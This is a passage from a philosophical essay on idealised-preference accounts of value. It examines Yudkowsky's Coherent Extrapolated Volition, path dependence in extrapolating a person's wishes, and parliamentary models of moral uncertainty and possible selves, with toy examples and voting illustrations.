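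The other main retreat is to require less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor knows everything about her options. If "full information" meant only what the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting theory. Murphy, who favours a simpler desire theory, also thinks a more modest condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Such an advisor would still be recognisably Ruth, and would not need to change her character to understand each option.

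But what a person can know depends on what has happened to her. After years of religious teaching, Ruth might be able to understand devotion from the inside but find certain arguments lifeless, while after years of rationality training the reverse might be true. The impossible advisor at least knew what both versions of Ruth know. A theorist who settles for a possible advisor has to say which experiences that advisor has had, which means choosing one route or allowing several.

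Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, draws a related point from the wording of Railton's formula, in which the informed self is supposed to want the actual person to want certain things. Shemmer argues that the informed self cannot want him to have a desire that would be irrational for him, and that to know whether a desire would be rational, one must specify a particular way he could come to have it. The informed self's advice is therefore limited by what she could reliably convey to him. Lonnie's advisor need only tell him that he is dehydrated. Ruth's two advisors could each describe a series of lessons that would lead her, by steps she would accept at the time, to the desire that advisor recommends.

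## Extrapolating humanity's wishes: the proposal of 2004 and the objection of 2008

Sidgwick, Railton and Lewis did not have to say how anyone would find out what the ideal self wants, because their theories could refer to an advisor whom nobody would ever consult. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to describe a goal that programmers could in principle give to a very powerful AI. This requires turning the idea of a wiser self into steps, and the steps have to come in some order.

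### From a definition to a procedure

The 2004 text begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. This is much like the bleach example, but Yudkowsky adds that Fred would regret taking box A and be satisfied with box B.

In the next version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and he has to say what the code of a friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education and perhaps greater intelligence, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that different "Everett branches" of Fred, parallel histories that split at quantum events, would probably write different AIs. So he accepts from the start that one man could take the same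 course of study and reach different conclusions. He adds that some of Fred's present wishes already apply. Fred may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with them.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure for working out a volition a "dynamic". The AI would start from what it knows about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, add its own knowledge of the facts, and work out what an improved Fred would want. Ideally, the result would match what Fred would believe and want if someone inserted new knowledge into his mind, had him think for a year, or let him grow up for fifty years. The AI would estimate this outcome without doing any of these things to him, and its estimate would be right or wrong as a matter of fact.

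Whoever writes such a procedure has to settle details that the philosophers could leave vague, such as which knowledge to insert, when to insert it and how long the person should think. But a procedure, unlike a definition, can stop without giving an answer. Yudkowsky allows that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want, and insists that the AI must not force an answer. He also denies that the result would have moral authority over anyone who disagreed with it. The procedure would mainly be used to find out what people would want in its place, which could be a better procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all.

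### The directions of improvement

Yudkowsky's summary of CEV says people should know more, think faster, be more like "the people we wished we were", and have grown up farther together. A later page on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, titled *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three directions in which to extrapolate a single person: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing herself better, with somewhat more self-control.

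The simplest way to extrapolate someone's wishes is to add knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, you bring her lemonade, because she would have asked for it if she had known. To illustrate considering more arguments, Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. Its example for self-knowledge is a person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would drop the campaign.

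The order of improvement could affect the campaigner's conclusions, though it makes no difference in the lemonade case. If he hears every argument about public dress while he is still bitter, he might adopt a principle that condemns green shoes, come to rely on it elsewhere, and keep it after he discovers his bitterness. If he sees the printout first, the principle may never appeal to him. Adding self-control raises a similar problem because, as Arbital notes, someone must say which parts of the self should control which others. Ruth might give control to her calculating side or her loyal side, depending on which she had learned to trust by then.

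Yudkowsky discusses the order of extrapolation most directly when he explains how an AI could tell what counts as wiser. The AI can work out which definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then which definition that wiser self would choose, and so on, perhaps until the definition stops changing. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self" because it would be circular to start with the definition she would choose if she were wiser.

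This avoids the circle, but it makes the route part of the method. In the toy model, either of Ruth's teachers could supply her first revised definition of wisdom, and every later round would start from it. The process might well reach one of her two steady states, but which one could depend on that first revision.

The clause about having grown up farther together adds other people to the route. People predictably influence one another, and some of this influence makes them kinder, so Yudkowsky thought the AI should try to model it. He did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become if she made her decisions "alone in a padded cell". The AI could leave out influences that people would not want to count, such as trash television, his example. On this view, Ruth's route includes the people she talks to as well as the lessons she takes.

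### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of what can go wrong in an extrapolation, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is high when a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable, random or too hard to compute. You might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events or on facts that nobody knows. Uncertainty about what sort of person to become can cause far more spread, because it may affect millions of other decisions. Extrapolation can also reduce spread. For example, someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person.

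Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's wishes. For example, your wish for a banana is muddled if you would not want the banana once you had it, but would complain indignantly if you did not get it.

Distance is how hard it is to explain a volition to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

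Path dependence does not show up as muddle. The person with the banana is unhappy either way, while Ruth ends up content and consistent on both routes. For the same reason, the test of regret that favours box B for Fred does not favour either route for Ruth. Path dependence does not show up as distance either, because both of her end points lie at medium distance. She could reach each through lessons she would accept at the time.

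Spread comes closest to detecting path dependence, but it can miss it too. Suppose the programmers put training in facts and logic first. The AI then extrapolates Ruth from 0.5 to 0.75 and on towards 1, and since nothing in the process is random or hard to predict, there is no spread. If they had put the religious teaching first, she would have gone just as predictably to 0. To detect the dependence, the AI would have to vary the order and count the differences in the result as spread. Yudkowsky does ask it to extrapolate a range of possibilities and to leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions not yet made. But the order of lessons in an imaginary education is not one of those decisions, because the programmers choose it unless they deliberately hand the choice over.

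In the 2004 text, coherence means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, provided these are neither muddled nor spread out. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent, so coherence isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect coherence. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor problem-solving, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that kind wishes add up while hostile ones cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes were compatible.

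Even if all of this is right, it concerns agreement between people, and people can agree completely after either of two routes that lead to opposite values. Suppose Ruth, a neighbour and a colleague all start at 0.5 and follow the same rules for accepting lessons. They all approach 1 if the AI gives them the rationality training first, and 0 if it gives them the religious teaching first. An AI that tried only one of these orders would find perfect coherence, whichever it chose.

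### Believers and their facts

Religion is a natural test of the first direction of improvement, because religious people's values are tied to their beliefs about what exists. Yudkowsky's main example is again Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. In fact he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. His people tell of celestial beings of pure energy, and Fred hopes to become one and hate nobody. When the AI extrapolates him, it finds that this wish not to hate grows stronger over the years, even after he realises that the celestial beings are a myth. It also finds that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.

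In this example, Fred can keep a religious value after losing the belief that came with it, because he already has the wish when he learns the truth. If he had learned as a boy that there are no celestial beings, he might never have formed it. This is a problem for wishes that a person has not yet formed, though not for extrapolating Fred's own, since that starts from the actual Fred, who already has the wish. Suppose that there is no afterlife, and that religious teaching would give Ruth a concern for the dying that would last even after she stopped believing in an afterlife. If the AI corrects her belief first, the teaching may no longer move her, and she may never acquire the concern, even though she ends with the same true beliefs about the afterlife in both cases.

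Yudkowsky also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who can build such an AI and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They consider what they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was about to build one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would refuse. They need advice general enough to lead someone out of errors he doesn't know he is making, and then they ought to follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the atheist to extrapolate his own wishes and, since they would still distrust him, to include everyone else in the world. They would also want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone, as they expect, to see the light of Islam. Yudkowsky evidently expected a different result, since he wrote, when discussing whether anyone should inspect it in advance, that he didn't want the terrorists to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists"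 and be tempted to meddle.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, criticise this story and the approach behind it. They read it as showing that the fundamentalists and the atheist agree on a single extrapolated volition of humankind. But the two sides agree only on a procedure, which each hopes will vindicate them, and they might stop agreeing once they saw the result. Leibo and colleagues also object that CEV treats all moral disagreement as the product of misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that our best selves would reject. Yudkowsky hoped that much of it was, but he allowed that it might not be.

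Their more damaging point is that there is no one correct way of reasoning that all people accept. Communities have what Leibo and colleagues call epistemic norms, which determine the kinds of argument they will listen to. Many communities refuse to base present decisions on long chains of hypotheticals, partly because such chains leave room for self-serving reasoning. Ruth's religious teacher holds such a norm. An AI that extrapolates Ruth by showing her every argument and letting the cleverest ones move her has in effect given her the rationality training. An AI that first let her adopt the teacher's suspicion of cleverness would be following a different norm. More knowledge and more arguments may therefore seem like neutral improvements only to people who already accept the norm of being moved by the cleverest arguments.

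### The exchange of 2008

In his 2008 post *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky used extrapolation to explain what moral words mean. He wrote that when he calls something right, he is referring to a huge computation that includes whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. He could therefore regard his present values as an approximation of the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

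A reader called Marcello replied in the comments that there was no particular reason to expect even one person's extrapolated wishes to be coherent. The order in which she hears the arguments, and her mood at the time, could influence which of them she comes to trust. These influences could be small at first and have large effects later. Even if everyone else agreed with her, she might have reached different conclusions had she heard the same arguments on another day.

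Yudkowsky's account of rightness excludes some ways of changing a person. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, because the pill would change what he does without changing the computation he refers to by "right". The account allows change through good arguments, and *The Meaning of Right* makes the standard for what counts as an argument part of the same computation. A mood fits neither case. If a bad night's sleep determines which of two real arguments Ruth trusts, everything she later builds on that argument depends on how she slept. The effect of the order of the arguments is even harder to exclude, because she has to hear them in some order, and no order is a neutral default in the way that not taking the pill is.

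Yudkowsky answered that a friendly AI should be built to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. He later explained that "coherent" in the name of his proposal was never a claim that they would. Where reflection has several attractors (end points that draw in whatever comes near them), the AI should keep satisfactory options open and not choose between them itself.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought this was not enough. *The Meaning of Right* itself describes human values as "godshatter", a thousand separate desires left over from natural selection, and Wei Dai saw little reason why such a collection should cohere under reflection. Marcello gives a mechanism by which one person's routes of reflection could diverge. Wei Dai's doubt goes further, because it questions whether those desires ever contained anything that would make the routes converge.

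The reply answers an engineer's question about what the machine should do if Marcello is correct, but it does not solve the problem for the account of what "right" means. If extrapolating someone's values gives no coherent result, then on that account nothing is right or wrong by her standards, and the word refers to nothing when she uses it. If the result is partly coherent, the word has a meaning for only some questions. One could accept this, as torekp accepted that some people are neither bald nor not bald. But it is a much larger concession for rightness than for baldness, and whether it is tolerable depends on how much the routes agree on.

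### If the routes agree on much, little or nothing

Suppose an AI extrapolates Ruth a thousand times, varying the order of her lessons and her moods, and 500 of the resulting Ruths end near each of the two stable end points. All of them want the house sold, because Ruth planned to give the money away and nothing on either route changed that. They all want her father cared for and would be angry if a buyer cheated her, but they disagree about who should get the rest of the money. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the AI could help with the sale, stop a fraudulent buyer, and let Ruth decide who gets the rest.

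A sensible friend might do the same, and if most of Ruth's choices were like this, path dependence would do little damage. Arbital illustrates the rule with a similarly favourable case, in which people coherently want not to be "eaten by paperclip maximizers" but have all sorts of preferences about pizza toppings, so an AI should protect them from the machines and not interfere with their choice of toppings. But the example assumes that disagreement is limited to unimportant things. Ruth's routes lead to the same answer about the buyer but to different answers on the question about which she wanted to become wiser. They might lead to the same answers on nearly all of her daily decisions and still differ on the two or three that shape her life.

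If agreement is scarce, inaction becomes costly. While the AI waits, the money sits in a bank, strangers whom it could have saved die, and her relatives go without help. Every one of the thousand Ruths might consider this the worst outcome. The 2004 text makes a stalemate more likely, because it sets a lower standard for blocking an action than for promoting one. If distant future selves would, with 80 per cent probability, attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons nobody now can understand, Yudkowsky would not have the AI fill people's lives with cheesecake, though he would have it stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. With two groups of 500, each might be able to block the other's gift. (He withdrew these rules as fixed parts of the first procedure before he had finished the text, because a requirement to compromise is hard to remove if people must compromise on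 how to remove it.)

The AI also can't always keep Ruth's options open. In the version of the toy model where she refuses some lessons, a first lesson from either teacher makes her refuse the other's. The AI could preserve both possibilities only by keeping her away from both teachers, which would stop her reflecting. If it does nothing, she will follow whichever teacher calls first. Yudkowsky would probably accept this, since he wanted people to invent their own philosophies and not take them from their extrapolated selves. It is reasonable to prefer that an accident in Ruth's own life decide this rather than a machine, but the AI's staying out doesn't make the accident a better guide to what is good for her.

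If the routes agree on nothing, the machine should shut down. Yudkowsky wrote that when there is too much chaos in humanity's volition, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". According to Arbital, a complete failure would be a sign that the programmers had picked a silly way to construe what people want. This is reasonable for short extrapolations, where some agreement should survive. Someone who learns that her orange juice is poisoned will not want to drink it, however she learns it, and a procedure that found no agreement even there would be suspect. In the toy model, all of Ruth's routes agree before the first lesson and diverge at that lesson. A programmer can therefore get more agreement by extrapolating less, but loses the wisdom that extrapolation was supposed to supply.

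The amount of agreement also depends on how the programmers choose the thousand runs. An AI measuring agreement between people can count each person once, but routes have no such natural unit. If the programmers think education normally begins with rationality training and start 900 runs that way, 90 per cent of the Ruths will want the money to go to strangers. Programmers with a different idea of a normal education would get the reverse. Velleman's objection to Brandt led to the same problem, since nobody could say how many times to count each picture of the same facts.

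Yudkowsky did consider trying a second order of evaluation. This is the order in which the AI computes things, such as whether it settles which desires count before it works out what the person wants, not the order of Ruth's lessons. If the first attempt gave no coherent answer, he would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates, then try one other order, and then give up. He sensibly ruled out searching through all possible orders, because a long enough search will find agreement by luck. Arbital similarly warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

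But on this plan the AI tries the second order only if the first has failed. If both orders would give coherent but conflicting answers, the AI would stop after the first and never discover the conflict. To detect path dependence, it would have to run the second order even when the first had succeeded.

In 2004 Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that different starting definitions of volition might settle into different results, each the best by its own standard, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change humanity's destiny. He did not mind this as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". Others have since developed and disputed this argument.

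### One person at a time, or everyone together

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restated the proposal as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine, and described parts of it that were still underspecified. An important choice for path dependence is whether to extrapolate each person separately and combine the results through negotiation, or to extrapolate people together, including all their influence on one another.

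Suppose the AI extrapolates each person separately. Ruth starts at 0.5, her brother at 0.8 and a cousin at 0.2, and a lesson can move them only if they accept it. Whatever order the AI uses, her brother refuses the religious teaching and ends at 1, and the cousin refuses the training and ends at 0. Ruth ends at 0 or 1, depending on which lesson comes first. When the three meet to negotiate, they are divided two to one, and the order of Ruth's lessons has decided which side has the majority. The order of their conversations cannot change anyone's values by then, though it might affect the bargain. With separate extrapolation, path dependence in values therefore arises only within each person's extrapolation, and the AI could look for it by extrapolating the same person more than once. It could also send several versions of Ruth to the negotiation, an idea close to the parliament of possible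 selves that others proposed from 2009 onward.

If the AI extrapolates the three together, the result can also depend on who talks to whom first. Suppose they take no lessons, and any two who talk meet halfway. If they all keep talking, all three approach 0.5, whatever the order. Now suppose nobody will move towards someone more than 0.35 away. If Ruth talks to her brother first, they both move to 0.65. The cousin, at 0.2, is now 0.45 away from them, and further conversation changes nothing. If she talks to the cousin first, those two move to 0.35, and her brother stays at 0.8 because he is now 0.45 away from them. With three people there are only three possible first conversations, but with billions the AI could try only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

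Joint extrapolation should produce more agreement, which is partly why Yudkowsky wanted people to have grown up together. But that agreement is weaker evidence that the routes converge. Ruth and her brother did not arrive at 0.65 independently, because each influenced the other. Smith's historical cases had the same weakness.

Yudkowsky also argued for starting with everyone together because a collective procedure could later decide to give each individual her own wish, whereas an AI that started with individual wishes could not switch to a collective procedure, since no one person's wish could rewrite the rules for all. Infants are his hardest case for the individual approach. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, and only its genes and its parents lead it to become one. An AI that extrapolated the infant's mind alone might turn it into a very powerful infant. He guessed that most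 people's extrapolated wishes would require it to grow up first, much as one might require a six-year-old to reach eighteen before deciding what to become next. With someone so young, the values at the end depend almost entirely on the upbringing that the extrapolation supplies.

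## Taking several paths at once: a parliament of possible selves, from 2009

An AI that extrapolates Ruth along a single route has to choose the route for her. It could instead follow many routes and let the resulting Ruths decide together what to do for the actual one. The rules for making that decision come from work on a different problem, how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true.

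### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, outlined a parliamentary model that he and the philosopher Toby Ord had devised for someone unsure which moral theory is right. She gives each theory a probability, and each theory gets a proportional number of delegates in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and she does what they decide.

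Bostrom imagines a person who gives 90 per cent probability to moral egoism, which says she should look after herself, and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, which says she should produce as much happiness as possible overall. The egoists win most votes, but the utilitarians can give way on minor issues in return for help with what they care about most. She might therefore donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

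Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor and left much of it unspecified. He later added that the delegates should not blackmail one another, though he could not fully specify what that rules out, and said he had no rule for setting the agenda. In the thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, LessWrong readers tried to formalise the model together, starting from these gaps.

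Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a fuller version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to the view that vertebrates matter too, 10 per cent to the view that all animals matter, and 20 per cent to an absolute ban on pork. She would order the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would settle on the curry, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 per cent strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly oppose the curry.

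### Possible selves in place of theories

In 2013 Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed a parliament of one person's possible selves. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different points in her life and following different developmental paths. It would appoint some of these versions to the parliament, where they would vote on various choices and trade with one another. The aim was to find that person's extrapolated volition, which an AI might have to work out, at least in part, before it could find humanity's.

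For Ruth, the AI might start from her at 30 and from her at 60. From each age, it might simulate one version of her who gets the rationality training first and another who gets the religious teaching first, which already gives four members. These members differ in starting age, which covers the differences between advisors that troubled Sobel, and in the order of their training, which covers path dependence.

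Muehlhauser and Williamson claim that this model avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Voting and trading turn the "too many voices" into one decision. The two objections to the amnesia model, about suddenly remembered lives and about insanity, do not apply because no member lives a series of lives and forgets them. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede the fourth objection, "better off dead", which is that a self who has known a perfected existence may undervalue an ordinary one. All the members might share that bias, in which case voting would not correct it.

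The parliament only partly answers the other three objections. It weighs the voices by their number of seats, which someone still has to set. Muehlhauser and Williamson also admit that no member will have lived every life, so none can compare her own life with all the others. The amnesia was meant to supply this knowledge. A Ruth who became a musician and a Ruth who became a farmer can each speak about her own life, but both would be guessing if they bargained over a third life that neither has lived.

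Yudkowsky replied in comments under the article that he had planned from the beginning to evaluate a spread of possibilities, and he called Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for combining them. He did not think there could be too many voices, and the only limit he saw was how many the available hardware could model.

He also had an answer to the objection that Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so an advisor who imagines dropping from her own life to Ruth's would see a terrible loss. But these judgements are inconsistent, and experimenters can use them to lead people into circular preferences, so any procedure that extracts consistent preferences must first convert them into judgements about outcomes. An advisor produced this way, with an accurate model of Ruth's reactions, would see that a modest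 improvement would delight Ruth.

This deals with Sobel's main worry, the contrast between the two lives, but it would not help if the advisor had come to care about things that an ordinary life lacks. Another commenter thought such an advisor would recommend raising Ruth to the advisor's level, not killing her. The advisor does seem likely to prefer that, but Ruth may not want to be raised.

### What a method of finding out has to get right

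Muehlhauser and Williamson offer the parliament only as a method of finding out what is good for a person, which may be imprecise, and not as a definition of that good. In their proposal, the AI needs to learn only enough about people's values to decide what sort of superintelligence to create so that everyone ends up in Yudkowsky's "Nice Place to Live". A small error about whether Ruth would prefer music to farming would hardly matter. They add that they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted.

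Yudkowsky explained the appeal of the parliament with a story about chess. A philosophy student advises a programmer to make the computer play "good moves", meaning wise and well-informed ones. The programmer can't use this advice because she needs a test for a winning position that a computer can run. With that test, she could in principle search every line of play and then look for approximations. Yudkowsky liked the parliament because it sounded like something a computer could carry out, and because it turned several possible volitions, even within one person, into one output. He did not claim that it was the final truth about value.

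Both replies face a difficulty, because a method can be slightly wrong only if there is a right answer. If Ruth's good is simply whatever she would want on reflection, and ten Ruths disagree because they took different routes, there may be no right answer. The modest target avoids part of this problem, since people can often agree that a world is pleasant to live in without agreeing about what is valuable. It helps less with Ruth's question of whether to give her money to strangers or to her relatives, because the world might be equally pleasant either way.

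### Ten Ruths and three options

The outcome can depend as much on the voting rule as on who the members are. Under plurality voting, each member votes for one option, and the one with the most votes wins. Under approval voting, members may approve as many options as they like. Under range voting, they score every option, and the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting. Each member votes for one option, but a lottery picks the winner, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

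Newberry and Ord prefer a lottery to plurality voting because under plurality voting a group with 51 per cent of the seats has complete power and no need to bargain. In a lottery every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority gains by winning over a few opponents. But a real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody wanted, so Newberry and Ord keep a trick from Bostrom's original proposal. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

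To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that an AI seats ten Ruths. Six had the rationality training first and want the money to go to strangers abroad (option A). Four had the religious teaching first and want it to go to her relatives and congregation (option B). Option C is to fund a clinic abroad that her congregation runs and where two of her cousins work. Each Ruth scores her best option 1 and her worst, which is the other group's favourite, 0. All ten score C at 0.8.

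Without bargaining, A wins a plurality vote by six to four, while a lottery gives A a 60 per cent chance and B 40 per cent. In the lottery, the six can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the four can expect 0.4. But C would give every Ruth 0.8, more than either group expects from the lottery, so all ten vote for C if they can bargain first.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* looks for a more exact account of the bargaining. One suggestion is to treat the lottery as the result if the parties make no deal, and then apply the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. Here C gives gains of 0.2 and 0.4, a product of 0.08, and no mixture of the three options does better. When a compromise suits one side much more than the other, the parties can mix it with another option. In one example from the thread,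 one delegate values the compromise at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. A two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of the second delegate's favourite gives each of them 0.6.

Now suppose the AI seats four Ruths who had the training first and six who had the teaching first. Only the number of each kind has changed.

| Rule | Six training-first, four teaching-first | Four training-first, six teaching-first |
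|---|---|---|
| Plurality, no bargaining | A wins | B wins |
| Lottery, no bargaining | expected values 0.6 and 0.4 | expected values 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Bargaining before the lottery | C wins | C wins |

The plurality result is reversed. C still wins because 0.8 is more than either group expects from the lottery, but it would not win under every division of seats. If nine of the ten Ruths had the training first, they would expect 0.9 from the lottery and would refuse to vote for C as a bloc. They might agree to give C a few votes to win over the tenth Ruth, but they would give most of their votes to A, and A would win the count.

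Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates believe the pretended lottery is real, but an AI running a parliament of selves would have to deceive Ruths it had extrapolated to know more. If the six worked out that the option with the most votes would win, they could ignore the offer of C and take A, which they value at 1. A real lottery needs no deception. It is harmless when all ten vote for C, but risky when some votes remain scattered.

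### From choosing a route to weighting routes

With a parliament, the AI doesn't have to choose one route for Ruth, but someone has to decide how many seats each route gets, and that decision determines whether A or B wins a plurality vote.

If a person is 60 per cent confident in a moral theory, that theory gets 60 per cent of the seats. It is hard to say what should decide each route's share of the seats. An AI might calculate a 60 per cent chance that the actual Ruth will take the training first, but this could be because the trainer lives nearer, which is no reason to give the possible Ruths who train first more say about what is good for her.

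One could give every route the same number of seats. Suppose there are three courses in rationality and two in religion, and the AI runs Ruth through them in every possible order. In the version of the toy model where she must accept a lesson before it can move her, her first lesson decides where she ends up. Three-fifths of the orders begin with rationality, so the Ruths who start there get six seats in ten. If someone merges two of the rationality courses and splits one of the religious courses in half, Ruth still learns the same things. But now only two courses in five are about rationality, so the Ruths who start there get four seats in ten and lose their majority.

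Moral theories cause less trouble of this kind. Newberry and Ord point out that it makes no difference whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism as a whole or nine delegates represent each of ten varieties that agree about the choice. The person assigned 90 per cent to utilitarianism before anyone divided it into varieties. The total for a group of routes, however, comes from counting them, so it depends on how one divides them.

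Ruth could choose the weights herself. One commenter on the 2013 article proposed fixing the rules of arbitration in advance, in a way the original person finds acceptable. Since Ruth now respects both teachers equally, she would probably ask for five seats each. This is reasonable and better than leaving the choice to a programmer, but it relies on her present judgement about how far to trust each teacher. She wanted to become wiser partly because she could not decide that. Her judgement might also change with training, so that next year she would ask for eight seats for one teacher and two for the other.

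If the parliament could reassign its own seats, a majority holding six seats could vote itself all ten. To give more seats to better routes, the AI would need a standard for good reflection, and the two groups of Ruths disagree about that too.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a similar question about people. Proposals for an AI to follow society's combined ethical views need a definition of society, which determines whose views count.

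Giving weight to several paths can still be better than choosing one. The AI doesn't need exact weights if the same option wins over a wide range of them. In the illustration, every Ruth prefers C to the lottery whether the seats divide seven to three, five to five or three to seven. An AI could try many divisions and act only on results that hold across most of them, which would fit Yudkowsky's rule of acting where wishes cohere. This works when a good compromise exists. If the clinic closed and left only A and B, the outcome would again depend on how the seats were divided.

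### Who may sit

Muehlhauser and Williamson worry that most of the lives a person could live might drive her insane. If the AI then filled the seats at random, most of the members could be insane, so they suggest that someone may have to select the members carefully. A Ruth who can no longer follow a conversation would be easy to rule out. But the Ruths near 1 might think that a woman who hears God answer her prayers has lost her mind, and the Ruths near 0 might think the same of a woman who works out on paper whether to visit her dying father. A test of sanity gives some routes a weight of zero, and people on different routes would write different tests.

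Yudkowsky's comments contain another possible test. He doubted that the right judgement about a life is always the one a person would make after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, and he did not want this to count as a reason to give it to him. He leaned towards judging a person's possible future experiences by her present values, including the experience of having new desires fulfilled. This test would exclude the addict, but it would not help divide the seats between Ruth's two groups, because at 0.5 her present values support both teachers.

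The AI would have to simulate the members accurately enough to know how they would vote, and Muehlhauser and Williamson note that this might create beings with moral claims of their own. A commenter quoted a passage on this problem from Iain Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. If a simulation is so detailed that the people in it hope and suffer, switching it off looks like killing them. A parliament makes the problem larger than a single advisor would, because it needs many such selves and each may have to live through years of education.

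Yudkowsky answered that the model should be abstract, so that nobody creates people while deciding whether to create them. He admitted he had no good idea how an advisor could judge conscious experiences without having any. Another commenter expected a practical system to use approximations rather than run many enhanced copies of anyone. Approximations may be enough to predict whether Ruth will want lemonade, but nobody knows whether they could predict how ten years of religious teaching would change her without simulating someone who more or less lives through those years.

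### Comparing how much the selves care

Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within one person when nobody accepts it as the final way to settle them between people. Part of the answer is that bargaining doesn't require such comparisons. Each Ruth in the illustration considered only whether she preferred C to the lottery.

Range voting does require comparing one member's scores with another's. If the ten Ruths simply add their scores, A gets 6, B gets 4 and C wins with 8. But a point may not mean the same to each of them, as with her advisors at 30 and 60. If the scores of the four who want B should count ten times, A gets 6, B wins with 40 and C gets 36.8. One remedy Newberry and Ord mention is to rescale everyone's scores to have the same variance (a measure of how widely scores spread). This gives each member an equal say, whether or not they care equally.

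Ignoring strength of preference also causes problems. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a single decision in which a slightly more probable theory marginally favours one option, while the other theory ranks that option as vastly worse. The delegates with almost nothing at stake win, and their opponents have nothing to trade. One proposed solution is to have the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up. Another is to add dummy motions that nobody will carry out, so that there is always something to trade. A third is to count strength of preference after all.

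Trading works best when the parliament considers many decisions together. Taking them one at a time can also lead it in circles. Suppose three equal groups of Ruths rank three places to live. The first group prefers the city, then the village, then the coast. The second prefers the village, then the coast, then the city. The third prefers the coast, then the city, then the village. Two-thirds of the Ruths then prefer the city to the village, two-thirds the village to the coast, and two-thirds the coast to the city. A parliament that voted on one move at a time could send Ruth through all three places and back to where she began, paying for each move.

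Newberry and Ord say that this problem disappears if the parliament makes a single decision about everything, but that no person could carry out such a deliberation. An AI that extrapolated Ruth once and then acted on the result might be able to. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) argued that the parliamentary approach is so underspecified that we mostly can't tell how it would behave. They used the mathematical theory of bargaining to define a definite version.

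### Advisors who still disagree

The parliament is meant as a method, but disagreement also poses a problem for definitions of the good and the right that appeal to idealised preferences. On theories such as Smith's, moral facts depend on what a community of idealised advisors would prefer. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks what the moral facts would be if those advisors disagreed.

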